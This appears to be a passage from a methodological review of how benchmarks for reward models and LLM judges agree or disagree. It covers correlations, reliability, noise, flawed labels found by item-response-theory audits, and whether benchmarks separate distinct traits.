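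Malik and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that other developers may have tuned their models to the first RewardBench. They found that scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 were less correlated for other developers' models than for their own, which had not been tuned this way. Tuning that raises a score on one benchmark without a matching gain in skill will lower that benchmark's correlation with the others.

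Two pairs of benchmarks in the table correlate at least moderately across every set of models. The correlation between RewardBench and RewardBench 2 is never below 0.81, and the correlation between PPE Correctness and RM-Bench is never below 0.60. These pairs are better candidates for a shared construct than RewardBench and RMB, although a shared method could also explain the agreement within each pair.

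### Why related models are not independent observations

Reward models are often closely related, but a correlation treats each one as a separate piece of evidence. Developers usually take an existing language model, called the base model, and train it further on pairs of answers, often the same public pairs that others have used. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the 20 best models on RewardBench either shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or were trained on very similar data.

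The eight older models have the same problem. Two come from the first Skywork series. LDL-Reward uses Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, as does one of those two, and INF-ORM's developers trained it on Skywork data, so four of the eight are related. If a lab released five slight variants of one model, and all five did well on RewardBench and badly on RMB, they would count as five pieces of evidence that the benchmarks disagree, although they would provide little more evidence than a single model.

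In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how much the base model matters. They trained 40 chat models of about 0.5 to 10 billion parameters into reward models on the same data and tested them on RewardBench. They chose the learning rate (how strongly each example changes the model) separately for each model, so that an unsuitable setting would not disadvantage any of them. They then repeated the experiment with a different method, which trains the model to predict ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity.

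About half of the top 30 RewardBench entries in December 2024 were built on Meta's Llama 3 models, the usual choice of base model at the time. Replacing a Llama 3 model with the best base model of similar size raised the score by 3% to 14%. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Google's Gemma 2 consistently did better than their Llama counterparts.

The base model's earlier training also affected scores. Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models on the same preference data, starting from four versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The reward model built from the raw version, which had only learned to continue text, scored 72.9 on RewardBench. The one built from a version that had also learned from example conversations scored 84.2. Two further stages of training, meant to improve the chatbot, lowered the score to 81.6 and then 80.2.

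The choice of preference data also affects which sections of a benchmark a reward model does well on. Malik and colleagues trained five base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on each of two datasets, one from Skywork and one called Tulu. All five did better on the safety and Focus sections of RewardBench 2 with the Skywork data, and better on factual accuracy with the Tulu data. Focus tests whether a reward model recognises an answer that stays on the question. One base model scored 93.7 on Focus and 62.9 on factual accuracy with Skywork data, compared with 71.3 and 74.3 with Tulu data.

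This can create correlations between benchmarks that don't come from a common skill. If researchers compare models trained on Skywork data with models trained on Tulu data, Safety and Focus scores will tend to rise together and fall as factual accuracy rises, because the two datasets have different strengths. With another pair of datasets, the same three sections might show a different pattern. To tell whether a correlation comes from the benchmarks or from how the models were built, a study would have to vary the base model and the training data independently, and include enough of each.

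### Agreement on the best model

For a developer who needs one good reward model, the order of the other 23 hardly matters. Ahrabian and colleagues therefore measured both correlation and the share of the top k models on one test that are also in the top k on another. They were studying a slightly different question, whether a base model's results on ordinary language model tests can predict how good a reward model it will make. Many of those tests had correlations of 0.8 or more with the RewardBench results, but their top k models included relatively few of the top k on RewardBench.

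Benchmarks can also agree on the best models when their overall rankings differ. Among the 24 older models in the Skywork appendix, RewardBench and PPE Preference have a rank correlation of only 0.16, but they share three of their top five. INF-ORM comes first or joint first on five of the seven benchmarks, second on RMB and third on RewardBench 2, where it is 0.2 points behind the leaders. A developer choosing the top model would have made much the same choice with any of the seven. Since then, the strongest new Skywork model has ranked first among open reward models on all seven.

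Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, give a reason to doubt that this settles the matter. They looked for answers that reward models disagree about, instead of using a fixed set. They took 1,000 questions, rewritten from existing tests so that the reward models would not have seen them, and collected five answers to each from a pool of 20 language models. They then compared ten reward models two at a time, and for each of the 45 pairings selected the ten pairs of answers where the two models' preferences differed most, which made 450 items. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 decided which answer in each pair was better.

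Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which has the highest RewardBench 2 score of the group, came last, agreeing with Claude on 24.9% of its items. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, an older model from the same company, came first with 91.6%. The rank correlation between the two tests is −0.29 across the eight of the ten models that have RewardBench 2 scores in the tables of Malik and colleagues or Liu and colleagues.

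When two reward models prefer different answers, only one of them can agree with Claude, so the average has to be close to 50% however good the models are. The 24.9% therefore doesn't mean that the model is usually wrong. The selection also depends on how Luo and colleagues put the models on a common scale. They rescaled each model's scores so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. A single extreme score can therefore shrink the gaps between all of a model's other scores and change which items they select. Every label comes from one judge, whose preferences may be closer to those of some reward models than others.

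The result shows that a model can lead on all seven fixed benchmarks and still come last on a different kind of test. Luo and colleagues see this reversal as evidence that fixed benchmarks overestimate how well some models handle unfamiliar questions. That is possible, but their test also differs from RewardBench 2 in its label source, its answers and how it selects items.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

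The largest comparison of judges also had mixed results. In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues tested 21 general-purpose language models from nine companies on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, collecting about 541,000 verdicts. They compared verdicts with the benchmarks' labels, repeated the same items three to five times to check each judge's consistency, and swapped the order of the answers to detect position bias.

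They ranked the judges by Cohen's kappa (κ), a measure of agreement that allows for lucky guesses:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A judge scores 0 if it agrees with the labels no more often than chance, and 1 if it agrees perfectly. Only some judges keep roughly the same rank on all three benchmarks.

| Judge | Rank on MT-Bench | Rank on JudgeBench | Rank on RewardBench |
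|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 13 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 20 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 18 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13 | 8 | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17 | 5 | 10 |

Eleven of the 21 judges change rank by at least four places between two of the benchmarks. In Norman and colleagues' table of ranks, the largest shift is 15 places, for Llama 3.3 70B, which is fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. Their text gives the largest shift as 14 places in some parts and 15 in others.

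The rank correlations calculated from their results are 0.89 for JudgeBench with RewardBench, 0.50 for MT-Bench with JudgeBench, and 0.51 for MT-Bench with RewardBench. MT-Bench is the only one of the three whose labels are human votes, so its lower correlations would fit a difference between measuring preference and measuring correctness.

Another possible explanation is that MT-Bench hardly separates the judges. Their κ values range from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, but from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. The judges ranked seventh to 17th on MT-Bench are within 0.03 of each other, so a tiny change in score could move one of them several places.

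The scoring rule also affects measured agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro agrees with 85% of the human votes on MT-Bench, but its κ is only 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about a third. That would reduce κ only to about 0.77, which is (0.85 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33). The rest of the gap probably comes from ties. The 85% excludes items where people voted for a tie, while κ appears to include them, so seldom declaring a tie would lower a judge's κ but not its percentage agreement.

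If we rank the judges by percentage agreement instead, MT-Bench's correlation with JudgeBench rises from 0.50 to 0.63, and its correlation with RewardBench rises from 0.51 to 0.73. The correlation between JudgeBench and RewardBench stays almost the same, at 0.88. The judges and their verdicts are the same in both rankings, so a good part of MT-Bench's apparent disagreement with RewardBench depends on how agreement is measured.

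The high correlation between JudgeBench and RewardBench also depends on which models are compared. The 21 judges range from a model with 8 billion parameters to the most capable systems available in April 2026. The correlation is 0.89 across all 21, but 0.70 among the ten that Norman and colleagues place in their newest tier. Among the 24 older reward models in the Skywork appendix, it is 0.47. General-purpose models differ greatly in overall ability, which probably helps on both benchmarks, while the older reward models differ more in their training data.

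Position bias may help explain the largest shift. When the order of the answers was swapped, Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict on 7.7% of MT-Bench items and 25.3% of JudgeBench items. Position seems to have affected its verdicts much more when the correct answer was hard to identify. Claude Opus 4.6 changed its verdict less often on JudgeBench (2.2%) than on MT-Bench (3.8%).

Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability on MT-Bench, at 0.992, despite its strong position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash was almost as repeatable, at 0.988, and favoured one position by about 62 to 38. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less repeatable, at 0.958, but split its choices almost evenly between the two positions.

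These rankings may not hold for the judges in normal use. Norman and colleagues switched off or restricted the ability of seven models to reason at length before answering, partly to keep the comparison fair. Reasoning could help more on JudgeBench's difficult questions than on MT-Bench's conversations, which would change the models' ranks and the correlations between the benchmarks.

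## How much of the disagreement is noise

Random error makes two benchmarks look less alike than they really are. Psychologists call this attenuation, and Charles Spearman, who also devised the rank correlation, gave a formula for it:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

Suppose two benchmarks measure the same skill, so that their true correlation is 1, but their reliabilities are 0.7 and 0.6. The correlation between their scores will then be about √(0.7 × 0.6), or 0.65. Random error accounts for the whole shortfall, though a developer who saw 0.65 might conclude that the benchmarks measure partly different things. This calculation assumes that the errors on the two benchmarks are unrelated. It applies to Pearson's correlation, but random error shrinks rank correlations by a similar amount.

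### One benchmark, two reliabilities

A table of scores is enough for a rough estimate of a benchmark's reliability. If a model gets a share p of n items right, the luck of which items the builders happened to include gives its score a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The square of that is the error variance, and

reliability ≈ 1 − (error variance ÷ variance of the models' scores).

The eight older reward models from the worked matrix average 64.6% on JudgeBench's 350 pairs, which gives a standard error of about 2.6 points and an error variance of 6.5. Their scores run from 59.7 to 70.2 and have a variance of 9.3, so the reliability is 1 − 6.5 ÷ 9.3, or about 0.3. The 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested score between 65% and 96% on the same benchmark. Their standard error is similar, at about 2.1 points, but their scores have a variance of 96, so the reliability is about 0.95.

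As with the correlations between benchmarks, the effect of noise depends on how widely the models' scores are spread. JudgeBench can rank judges that differ by 30 points, but it is too noisy to rank reward models that mostly differ by three or four.

The reliability estimate of 0.3 is probably too low, because all eight models answered the same pairs. If those pairs are unusually hard, every score drops and the order stays the same, but the calculation counts the drop as error. The ranking is affected only by luck that favours one model over another. If the correlation between two models' right and wrong answers is φ, the error variance that matters for the ranking is the original error variance multiplied by 1 − φ. With a φ of 0.3, the reliability would rise from 0.3 to about 0.5.

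The scoring method, by contrast, lowers the first estimate from 0.3 to 0.1, because it adds noise by giving small subject areas as much weight as large ones. Liu and colleagues report a plain average over four areas, and JudgeBench has 154 pairs on knowledge but only 42 on coding, so one coding pair moves the average by 0.6 points and one knowledge pair by less than 0.2.

The table below applies the simple method, which treats items as independent and equally weighted, to other benchmarks.

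| Benchmark | Models | Standard deviation of scores | Standard error | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 8 older reward models | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| PPE Correctness | 8 older reward models | 1.3 | 0.4–1.0 | 0.4–0.9 |
| PPE Preference | 8 older reward models | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.96 |
| JudgeBench | 21 judges | 9.8 | 2.1 | 0.95 |
| MT-Bench | 21 judges | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The reliability of PPE Correctness is given as a range because the benchmark takes five pairs from each question. The reliability is at the top of the range if the five pairs are independent, and at the bottom if together they carry no more information than a single pair.

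Some benchmark builders publish their margins of error. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can match individual users' preferences, gives 95% intervals of about ±3 points, based on 767 to 1,074 questions in each area. The equivalent for JudgeBench is ±5 points. *Personalized RewardBench* concludes that its rankings are robust, which is fair for models whose scores are far apart. But on PPE Correctness, only 3.8 points separate the first and last of the eight older reward models, so an interval six points wide would cover them all.

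Judges also add noise, because they can change their verdict when rerun on the same item. In Norman and colleagues' repeated runs, average agreement between a judge's own verdicts was 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench, where 1 is complete agreement. These changes partly cancel out over hundreds of items, so they matter less for a ranking than for any single verdict.

### Too few models

Even if the benchmarks were perfectly reliable, a correlation from a handful of models would be uncertain, because a different handful could give a different correlation. The usual way to get a 95% confidence interval for a correlation r is to convert r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models, and convert the two results back to correlations.

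RewardBench and PPE Correctness have a correlation of 0.26 among the eight older reward models, with a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 0.8 (Fisher z = 0.27 ± 0.88). The true correlation could therefore be strongly positive or substantially negative. MT-Bench and JudgeBench have a correlation of 0.50 among the 21 judges, with an interval from about 0.1 to 0.8. This interval excludes a negative correlation but includes anything from very weak to strong.

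These intervals are still too narrow because they assume the models are independent, when many share a base model or training data. They also cover only the uncertainty from sampling models from a single population. RewardBench and RMB have a correlation of 0.95 among the eight models, with an interval from 0.74 to 0.99, but 0.04 among the 24 older models. The eight were among the leading models of their time, not a random draw from the 24, so their interval can't be used to estimate the correlation among the others.

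### Ceilings and compressed scores

A benchmark can also become less reliable as models improve, because once most models get nearly everything right, their scores can differ only slightly. On JudgeBench, error rates of 4% and 2% correspond to 14 and seven wrong pairs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On RewardBench, the best eight of the 21 judges have κ values (agreement corrected for chance) between 0.871 and 0.898, so their order means little.

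Scores on MT-Bench bunch together well below 100% because its labels are human votes, and people often disagree. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, for example, κ rises from 0.31 to 0.49 to 0.61 on JudgeBench but barely changes on MT-Bench (0.451, 0.451 and 0.457). MT-Bench has nearly seven times as many items as JudgeBench, but its estimated reliability for the same judges is lower (0.8 against 0.95) because their scores are so close together.

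When most reward models score near the maximum on a benchmark, its correlations with every other benchmark weaken, including benchmarks of the same skill. Low agreement with a saturated benchmark is therefore poor evidence that it measures something different. Harder items would fix this if their labels are correct.

### An audit of the labels

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, checked this on 20,986 items from RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, JudgeBench and three multiple-choice tests of science and mathematics. They ran 114 models from 2023 to 2026 on these items, including six reward models, after leaving out models whose pattern of right and wrong answers nearly duplicated another's.

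Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. Land and Bikel used a version with four parameters per item:

P(model agrees with the label) = c + (d − c) ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The parameter a sets how sharply the item separates weaker from stronger models. The floor c is the chance that a very weak model agrees with the label, and the ceiling d is the chance that a very strong one does.

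For a correctly labelled pair, c is about 0.5 and d is close to 1. If the label is wrong, weak models still guess, but strong models choose the other answer, so d is close to 0. On an item with a = 2 and b = 0, a weak model with θ = −2 agrees with the label about half the time, whether the label is right or wrong. A strong model with θ = 2 agrees 99% of the time if the label is right and 1% of the time if it is wrong.

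Land and Bikel first estimated the models' abilities from 16,300 items on which better models tended to do better, so that wrong labels would not distort the scale. They then fitted every item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0, and flagged the item if d = 0 fit the answers better. After dropping items with no clear majority answer and those on which all the generative models agreed, they tested 19,164 items and flagged 874, or about 5%.

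GPT-5.4 checked the flags by reading strong models' arguments for and against each label and deciding whether the label was right. It found that 81% of the flagged labels were wrong or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the others. Excluding matters of taste, 95% of the labels on the 200 most suspicious items were wrong.

Ranking items by how often the ten best models reject the label is simpler and does nearly as well, giving 91.5% instead of 95%. Both methods and the GPT-5.4 check depend on strong models being right when they agree. Taking GPT-5.4 out of the 114 models barely changed the ranking of items, but this doesn't rule out a mistake that many strong models share. For example, the test flagged six questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions written and checked by experts, apparently because strong models had converged on a plausible wrong answer. A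 flag is therefore a reason to look at an item again, and the percentages below are not exact error rates.

| Benchmark | Share of tested items flagged | Section with the highest share |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 4% | Chat (13%) |
| RM-Bench | 7% | Hard chat comparisons (32%) |
| JudgeBench | 9% | Knowledge (14%) |
| RewardBench 2 | 10% | Precise instruction following (21%) |
| Three multiple-choice tests | 0.5% | GPQA Diamond (4%) |

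The 9% figure for JudgeBench probably overstates the share of wrong labels. If 9% of the labels were wrong, a judge that was always right would score about 91%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 96%.

### Where bad labels come from

Most of the errors that Land and Bikel found by hand come from mechanical rules for building or checking pairs. In RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the rejected response has the more elaborate style, the chosen response is sometimes too short to be an answer. For one prompt that asks for a program to find the common elements of two arrays, the chosen response only restates the task in a sentence, while the rejected response has a working program. A reward model that prefers the program loses a point, as if it had preferred it for its style. The hard score is supposed to measure resistance to style, so a 32% flag rate on these comparisons is a serious problem.

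Other errors come from older datasets. One JudgeBench question asks how far a hawk's prey travels along its curved path after being dropped from 180 metres. The correct answer is 209.1 metres, but the answer key changed to 198.7 when the original problem was converted to multiple choice for MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test. JudgeBench uses the changed key and pairs a response of 198.7 with one of 202.7, although both are wrong.

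The remaining items have no single best answer. One RM-Bench item pairs two solutions to a small programming task that have identical code and differ only in the surrounding explanation. Such pairs do little harm in training data, where noise averages out over many examples, but a benchmark marks the model's choice on each pair as right or wrong.

Wrong labels mostly compress the scores if a model's own mistakes are unrelated to them. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a model that picks the better answer 90% of the time will score 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, and one that picks it 70% of the time will score 66%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16, but the order stays the same. Wrong labels can change the order when some models agree with them more than others do.

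### The reward model that agreed with the wrong labels

Five of the six reward models in the audit agree with the flagged labels about as often as other models do. The exception, Skywork-Reward-V2's 8-billion-parameter Llama model, agrees with 78% of the flagged labels on the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for its peers.

Land and Bikel offer two explanations. The training data may have accidentally included benchmark items (contamination), since Skywork used 40 million pairs from public datasets, and some of those datasets probably share sources with the benchmarks. Alternatively, the developers may have tuned the data and the choice of model to the benchmarks without training on their items.

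Liu and colleagues tried to keep benchmark items out of the training data. They removed any training pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. A stricter check, on runs of five to 13 words in both prompts and responses, found no real overlap. Such checks can miss reworded items, and they can't detect tuning to the benchmarks. Tuning is possible because Liu and colleagues tracked average benchmark scores during training and used them to compare methods of selecting data. The model may also have learned the same rules of thumb that produced the bad labels. Skywork has not released the V2 training data, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

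The direct effect on its scores is modest. About 10% of RewardBench 2 items have flagged labels, so matching 78% of those labels instead of 38% adds about four points, while Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama models lead the best older reward model on that benchmark by seven to ten. But a model trained on the wrong labels was presumably trained on the right ones too, and the audit can't measure how much that helped. Inflated scores would also fit Luo and colleagues' finding that such a model came last on newly collected answers.

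The six reward models also share a pattern of strengths. When Land and Bikel estimated ability separately for each part of the collection, reward models did better than their own average on preference benchmarks, especially RewardBench 2 and the safety part of RM-Bench, and worse on multiple-choice mathematics. The differences are typically 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations of ability across all 114 models. The format may explain part of this, since a reward model has to score each multiple-choice option as if it were a chatbot's reply, and such options are unlike most of its training data.

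### When errors repeat themselves

The attenuation formula corrects only for random error, which shrinks as a benchmark grows. Wrong labels are a systematic error, so a version of JudgeBench built the same way with ten times as many pairs would have about the same share of them. Judges also make systematic errors, which some popular statistics hide.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tested statistics from classical test theory, which treats a score as a true value plus random error. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten points, so that the correct verdict on every point was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged which points each answer contained, and 180 of its outputs were usable. It was wrong on 4.72% of the points.

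Zhu calculated KR-20, a standard reliability coefficient that measures how consistently the points on a checklist rank the answers. It was 0.5223 for Claude's verdicts and 0.5231 for the error-free ones, so it does not measure how reliable Claude is as a judge. In simulations with the same error rate, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. JudgeBench's two reliabilities differ for the same reason, though the spread there is among models rather than answers. Two other statistics, which describe pass-or-fail decisions, were only 0.54 to 0.68 and 0.75 to 0.85 for a perfect judge.

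Claude's errors were also far from random. It accepted 10.4% of the points missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. KR-20 was 0.52, but it would have averaged 0.47 if the same number of errors had fallen at random, so consistent mistakes made the verdicts look more reliable.

This is a problem for fixed thresholds. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, estimate the quality of each answer from a judge's ratings and calculate

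reliability = variance of the estimates ÷ (variance of the estimates + average uncertainty of an estimate).

Choi and colleagues accept reliability values above 0.7 and take a low value to mean that the model is basically unfit for judging. If the average uncertainty is 0.2, reliability is 0.83 for a set of answers whose estimates have a variance of 1, and 0.60 for a more uniform set with a variance of 0.3. The same judge would pass on the first set and fail on the second, even though its average uncertainty is the same on both. Zhu makes this objection but credits Choi and colleagues with varying the judge's instructions through typos, line breaks and synonyms. How much the ratings change under such edits does show something about the judge. Zhu argues that any other claim about a judge requires answers whose correct verdicts are known.

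Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, show that random error can explain very little of the disagreement between raters when errors are systematic. They had 17 open models rate 1,600 news summaries that people had already rated, and used a statistical model to separate each summary's quality from each rater's strictness. The quality estimates had a reliability of 0.95 for the language models and 0.86 for the people, but the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.37. Spearman's formula, which corrects for random error, raises the correlation only to 0.37 ÷ √(0.95 × 0.86), or 0.41.

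The choice of raters matters more. With only the three expert raters and the seven larger models, the rank correlation was 0.69. Even then, people and models had trouble with different summaries. Cong and colleagues measured difficulty by how far each summary's ratings strayed from their statistical model's predictions. On this measure, the rank correlation between people and models was 0.09, both for the full panels and for the smaller ones. The result was similar in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of model-written reasoning about human rights cases, where three LLM judges agreed with each other far more than three human annotators did, but did not agree with the humans.

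A bias shared by the judges that label two benchmarks raises the correlation between them, while a bias in only one benchmark's labels lowers it. Correcting for attenuation removes neither effect, because the formula treats any repeatable variation as part of the true score.

### What remains after noise

We can apply the formula and the intervals to actual disagreements between benchmarks. The third column shows the correlation we would expect if two benchmarks ranked the models identically except for random error in the items.

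| Benchmarks and models | Observed rank correlation | Expected with identical true rankings | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench and PPE Correctness, 8 older reward models | 0.43 | 0.4–0.5 | −0.4 to 0.9 |
| RewardBench and PPE Correctness, 8 older reward models | 0.26 | 0.6–0.9 | −0.5 to 0.8 |
| MT-Bench and JudgeBench, 21 judges ranked by accuracy | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| RewardBench and RMB, 24 older reward models | 0.04 | 0.98 | −0.4 to 0.4 |

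Noise in the items is enough to explain why JudgeBench and PPE Correctness, which both test for correct answers, rank the eight reward models differently. It is not enough to explain the low correlation between RewardBench and PPE Correctness, but with only eight models, that correlation could still be due to chance in which models Liu and colleagues included. Correcting for random error raises the correlation between MT-Bench and JudgeBench from 0.63 to about 0.73, so noise explains some of their disagreement, but probably not all of it.

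Neither kind of noise can explain the disagreement between RewardBench and RMB. Both have thousands of items, and the 24 models' scores differ widely on each. QRM-Gemma-2-27B, third on RewardBench, scores 12 points below the average on RMB, which is more than ten standard errors. Even if family ties among the 24 models meant they carried only as much information as 12 independent models, the interval would reach only about 0.6. Either the benchmarks measure different qualities, or their builders made and labelled the pairs in ways that favour different models.

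## Whether the benchmarks tell different qualities apart

RewardBench and RMB rank the 24 older reward models in almost unrelated orders, and noise cannot explain the disagreement. If the two benchmarks measure different qualities, tests of one quality should agree with each other more than with tests of the other. Researchers can check this using correlations, individual answers, or a statistical model that separates general ability from specific skills.

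### How to test for separate traits

Suppose that two mathematics benchmarks have a correlation of 0.8, two safety benchmarks have a correlation of 0.7, and the correlation between a mathematics benchmark and a safety benchmark averages 0.3. The heterotrait–monotrait ratio (HTMT) divides the average correlation between traits by the geometric mean of the correlations within them:

HTMT = 0.3 ÷ √(0.8 × 0.7) = 0.40.

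If the average correlation between tests of different traits were 0.7, its ratio to the average correlation between tests of the same trait would be 0.94. A common rule is that a ratio above 0.85 means the tests don't separate the traits. Dividing by the same-trait correlation matters because noisy tests correlate weakly with everything, which could otherwise look like separation.

Individual answers allow a finer test. Researchers hide some of the answers, fit two item response models to the rest, and see which predicts the hidden answers better. One model gives each test-taker a single ability for both benchmarks, and the other gives it a separate ability for each. For example, one chatbot might get 90% of mathematics items and 50% of safety items right, while another gets the opposite results. A single ability would put both chatbots in the middle and predict about 70% on both sets of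 items, whereas two abilities would predict both patterns well. If the chatbots that do well on one benchmark do equally well on the other, the second ability does not improve the predictions.

A bifactor model assumes that every score reflects a general factor, a specific factor for its trait, and error:

score = a × general factor + b × specific factor + everything else.

Suppose the factors are uncorrelated and every benchmark has a loading of a = 0.8 on the general factor and b = 0.4 on the factor for its own trait. Two benchmarks of the same trait then have a correlation of 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.80, and two benchmarks of different traits have a correlation of 0.8² = 0.64. The HTMT is 0.64 ÷ 0.80 = 0.80, which is close to failing even though the traits are distinct. Removing the general factor makes the distinction clear, because the correlation between traits drops to 0 while the correlation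 within a trait is 0.16 ÷ 0.36, or 0.44.

### Fifty-six benchmarks of general models

The most thorough study of this kind tested chatbots that answer questions, so it applies to reward models and judges only by analogy. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 chatbots from 31 model families on 56 benchmarks. Seventeen test capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation), and the other 39 test seven safety concepts, such as refusal, bias and privacy. They labelled each benchmark with a concept, based mainly on what its builders said it measured, then compared the chatbots' rankings across benchmarks with the same label and across benchmarks with different labels.

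They dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings looked unreliable. On four of these, the best model scored barely above the median one. On the other four, three models ranked in a different order than in HELM, an established collection of benchmark results, apparently because some models gave their answers in the wrong form. For example, bAbI's instructions call for one-word answers, but 52 of its 1,000 items need two words, such as "west north". Forty-seven of the 53 models got all 52 wrong.

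This left 48 benchmarks for comparing rankings. Of these, 37 had right-or-wrong answers, so they could also be used to test whether one ability explained the results as well as two. That test used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher predicted chance of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. The table shows how much AUC improved when each benchmark had its own ability. A value near zero means a single ability predicted the answers about as well.

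| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Same capability concept | 0.012 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| Two knowledge benchmarks | 0.002 |
| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| One ethics, one capability | 0.012 |
| Two refusal benchmarks | 0.021 |
| Two over-refusal benchmarks | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

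Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models differently. Many of the correlations among refusal, safety detection and bias benchmarks were close to zero or negative. Of these concepts, safety detection is the closest to an oversight model's job, because it includes tests of whether a model can recognise unsafe text. A concept such as bias may have several parts that need not correlate, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that these benchmarks are badly made.

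Among capability benchmarks, a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark often agreed as closely as two reasoning benchmarks did. Assuming that the two benchmarks in a pair measured separate abilities explained no more for the mixed pair than for the reasoning pair. Only summarisation was distinct from the other capabilities. Ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour benchmarks also correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other, though some of these correlations were negative.

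The clearest separation was between refusal and over-refusal. Refusal benchmarks contain harmful requests that a model should turn down, while over-refusal benchmarks contain harmless requests that it should answer. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. A single tendency to refuse could explain this without two underlying traits, because it would raise one score and lower the other. The one-ability model can't represent scores that move in opposite directions, so part of the 0.062 may come from that limitation. Developers still need both tests, because a model that refuses everything would get full marks on the refusal benchmarks.

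BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, may largely measure reasoning ability rather than bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly on average with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). When companies release a new commercial model, BBQ is often the only bias result they publish.

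The way a benchmark marks answers also affected the rankings. For the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, Desai and colleagues predicted each pair's correlation from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a scoring format (multiple choice, exact match with a reference answer, or marking by an LLM judge). The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between LLM marking and the other formats, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058.

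But this comparison can't easily separate the quality a benchmark is meant to test from the benchmark's format, because an LLM grades all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning ones. The estimates therefore depend a good deal on the exception, a multiple-choice refusal benchmark that ranks models much as other multiple-choice tests do.

Desai and colleagues got similar results for models released before and after October 2024. However, they did not control for general ability, which could hide a real difference between reasoning and knowledge, as in the bifactor example.

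### What the general factor might be

A set of correlated benchmarks usually has one dominant factor, which could be general ability or something simpler, such as a model's size or release date.

The factor that Kearns found in the Open LLM Leaderboard accounted for 72% of the variation shared by 19 reasoning and language tasks. Model size explained about 47% of the differences between models on this factor. Removing the effect of size from every task lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains only part of the agreement between tasks.

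The factor's dominance also depended on the scale of the scores. When Kearns converted the percentages to a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the largest factor's share fell to 41%, even in a model that didn't adjust for size. The change of scale may therefore have reduced the factor's dominance more than the adjustment for size did.

Size has a stronger role in *AI Cartography*, in which Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks from the same leaderboard. They preferred a bifactor model to five other structures for its balance of fit, prediction and simplicity. The general factor increased with model size, and this relationship was very stable. Most of the specific factors hardly changed with size, apart from the one for MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge.

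The specific factors didn't match the benchmarks' names very well either. When Hardy and colleagues shuffled questions randomly between benchmarks, the more flexible structures still fitted the data well. The researchers suggest that some skills and some quirks of testing span the benchmarks. A factor named after a benchmark may therefore not be the skill that the benchmark's builders had in mind.

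Companies often don't publish the size of their newest models, so *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used release date instead. The data came from a public leaderboard in July 2026 and covered 96 model configurations (models at particular reasoning settings) that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks were "economic", meaning that they imitate paid professional work or tasks that involve using software tools.

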